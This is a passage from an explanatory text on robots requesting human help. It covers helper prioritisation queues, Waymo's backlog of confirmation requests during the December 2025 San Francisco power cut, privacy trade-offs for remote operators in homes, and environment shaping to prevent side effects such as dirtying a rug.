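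The software gives every robot a priority score at each step. Helpers spend a minimum time on their current robot, then go to the unassisted robot with the highest score. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a helper is free. The best-performing version puts stuck robots first, then those unsure what to do, then those at risk of getting stuck. At the very start, it leaves stuck robots idle because an untrained robot would soon get stuck again and the helpers can achieve more by teaching.

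Hoque and colleagues tried this with 100 simulated robots on three tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four legs, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The method completed more tasks than the alternatives on all three, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times as high. But the ten helpers were computer programs that always gave the same response to the same situation. In a trial with four real arms pushing blocks and two people helping over the internet, the method did only slightly better than the alternatives. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good moves. The robot then becomes unsure which move to copy, and its uncertainty looks like a need for help.

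The method also assumes that people can switch between robots instantly and understand each new scene perfectly. A helper who was just looking at a carton in one aisle would need a few seconds to understand the scene at a doorway in another, so real queues would move more slowly.

The measure has the same weakness for side effects as *PACT*'s clarification utility. A robot that delivers its carton but scrapes a wall on the way earns the full reward. The order of priority would also have to change. If all questions take about the same time to answer, helpers minimize the total harm from waiting by starting with the robot whose wait does the most harm per minute. A robot holding glassware should therefore come before one stuck in an empty corner.

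Robots can also ask before they have to stop. Hoque and colleagues mention earlier research that estimates how long each mobile robot has left before it stops, and sets priorities accordingly. A robot whose map shows that it will reach the carpet in a minute could use that minute to wait for an answer.

### Questions that arrive together

The queueing formula assumes that questions are independent, which is false when many robots meet the same problem at once. If a leaking roof wets the stock and all 100 robots ask within a few seconds, five helpers need half an hour to answer them all.

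Something similar happened on the road on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that their choice is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that requests for confirmation spiked. The backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

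The stopped cars also got in each other's way. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first. That is difficult if remote helpers deal with each car separately. Similarly, the robot at the front of a line in a warehouse aisle would need its answer before the robots behind it.

As the power cut went on, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The cars in the middle of the street had asked before reaching a stable state such as being parked.

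After the December power cut, Waymo decided to have its cars ask for confirmation less often. It had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. This makes sense if the cars were usually right, as Waymo implies, although it does not report how often a person overruled them.

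Information about a shared cause can also justify more caution. If the robots learn that the roof has leaked, each damp patch is more likely to mean a weak carton. Once the queue raises the penalty for asking a question above 9.5, the robots should stop asking about glassware too. They should then leave every carton with more than a 5% chance of being weak, and lift the rest.

Another option is to group the questions. The supervisor could say once that the robots should leave everything from the wet bay, and the software could send that answer to the whole fleet. This would clear the queue in 90 seconds. But if the supervisor mistakenly said yes, the robots would crush many cartons instead of one, so the supervisor should look at several cartons before answering.

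### Remote helpers and private homes

Some companies already keep people on call for their robots. Hoque and colleagues list Amazon, Nimble and Plus One, which use robots in warehouses, and the taxi companies Waymo and Zoox. The robots they describe call for help when they are at risk or can't make progress. A robot about to cross a clean carpet with dirty wheels is in neither situation, so it would not call unless its designers had also told it to call about possible side effects.

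In a warehouse, the remote helper can work for the company that owns the goods and have clear instructions about what is worth risking. The robot can also put a carton it is unsure about in a separate area, so that it doesn't need an immediate answer, but a person then has to move the carton later.

A home robot's owner may be out all day and take hours to answer a question sent to their phone. A remote operator could reply much sooner, but the owner would lose some privacy because a stranger has to look into the house. To judge whether a lamp's cord runs through the handle of a pitcher, the operator needs a clear view of the table, which would also show any letters or medicines on it. A robot could limit what the operator sees by sending a single cropped picture instead of live video, blurring faces, and keeping out of rooms that the owner has closed to remote viewing. But each measure also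 removes context that the operator may need.

Remote operators can often answer questions of fact, such as where a cord runs. But neither an operator nor a guest can accept damage on the owner's behalf, so the robot should ask only the owner for permission. If it can't reach the owner, it should keep to the bare floor or leave the task until later.

### Changing the room

People can also remove the need for a question, for example if the owner rolls up the rug before going out. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping and give examples from Amazon, which rearranged its warehouses, covered skylights to reduce glare, and turned air-conditioning units to blow sideways. Amazon made those changes to help its robots work better, but similar changes can prevent side effects.

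In their method, the robot plans its task as usual and shows the person some sample runs. The person estimates the harm these would do and, if it is more than they will tolerate, picks the change with the highest value of

(harm before the change − harm after it) − cost of the change

The robot then makes a new plan for the changed room. If it can no longer do its task well enough, or if the harm has not decreased, the person undoes the change and tries a different one.

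The box-pushing simulation deducts 5 for dirtying the rug, 0.2 per square for covering it with a protective sheet, and 0.4 per square for removing it. If the robot would dirty a 12-square rug once, the sheet gives a net gain of 2.6 (5 − 2.4) and removing the rug gives only 0.2 (5 − 4.8), so the person should lay the sheet. For a 30-square rug, the deduction for the sheet would be 6, which is more than the penalty it prevents in a single run. If the robot makes the same run every day, however, the person can spread that deduction over many runs.

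Changes like these work even if the robot's model leaves out the thing at risk. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared shaping with having a robot learn from approval and rejection without information about floor surfaces. Shaping prevented the side effects, but the learning robot could not, because it had no way to connect a rejection with the rug.

In that simulation, the person had 24 possible changes to choose from. Trying no more than three, chosen to differ from each other, worked about as well as considering all of them and halved the number of attempts. This shortcut worked less well in a driving simulation, where the changes included filling potholes and lowering speed limits. Considering every change there prevented all the side effects once the helper had seen ten planned runs, but trying only four left some. The cars also had to be allowed to take journeys that cost up to 25%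 more.

The helpers in these tests were simulated, and they could work out the robot's whole plan from its sample runs. A real owner might not foresee that the robot will also cross the rug on its way back to its charger. The owner also has to think of the harm to prevent it, and one who has never considered that the varnish scratches will not put down a mat.

If the owner would give permanent permission to cross the carpet, answering one question is less work than rolling up the carpet. Changing the room is more useful when the owner would say no, or when the answer would depend on how dirty the wheels are each time. A coarse mat in the hall that cleans the wheels could save the robot from asking on every errand. In a warehouse, racks that keep cartons off a wet floor would save robots from asking about damp patches, and bays along the aisles would give them somewhere to wait when they still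 have to ask.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested robots that did one task repeatedly, and they warn that these changes, if permanent, may hinder other tasks or other robots, or create new side effects. For instance, a rolled-up rug in the hall may block the vacuum cleaner or trip the owner.
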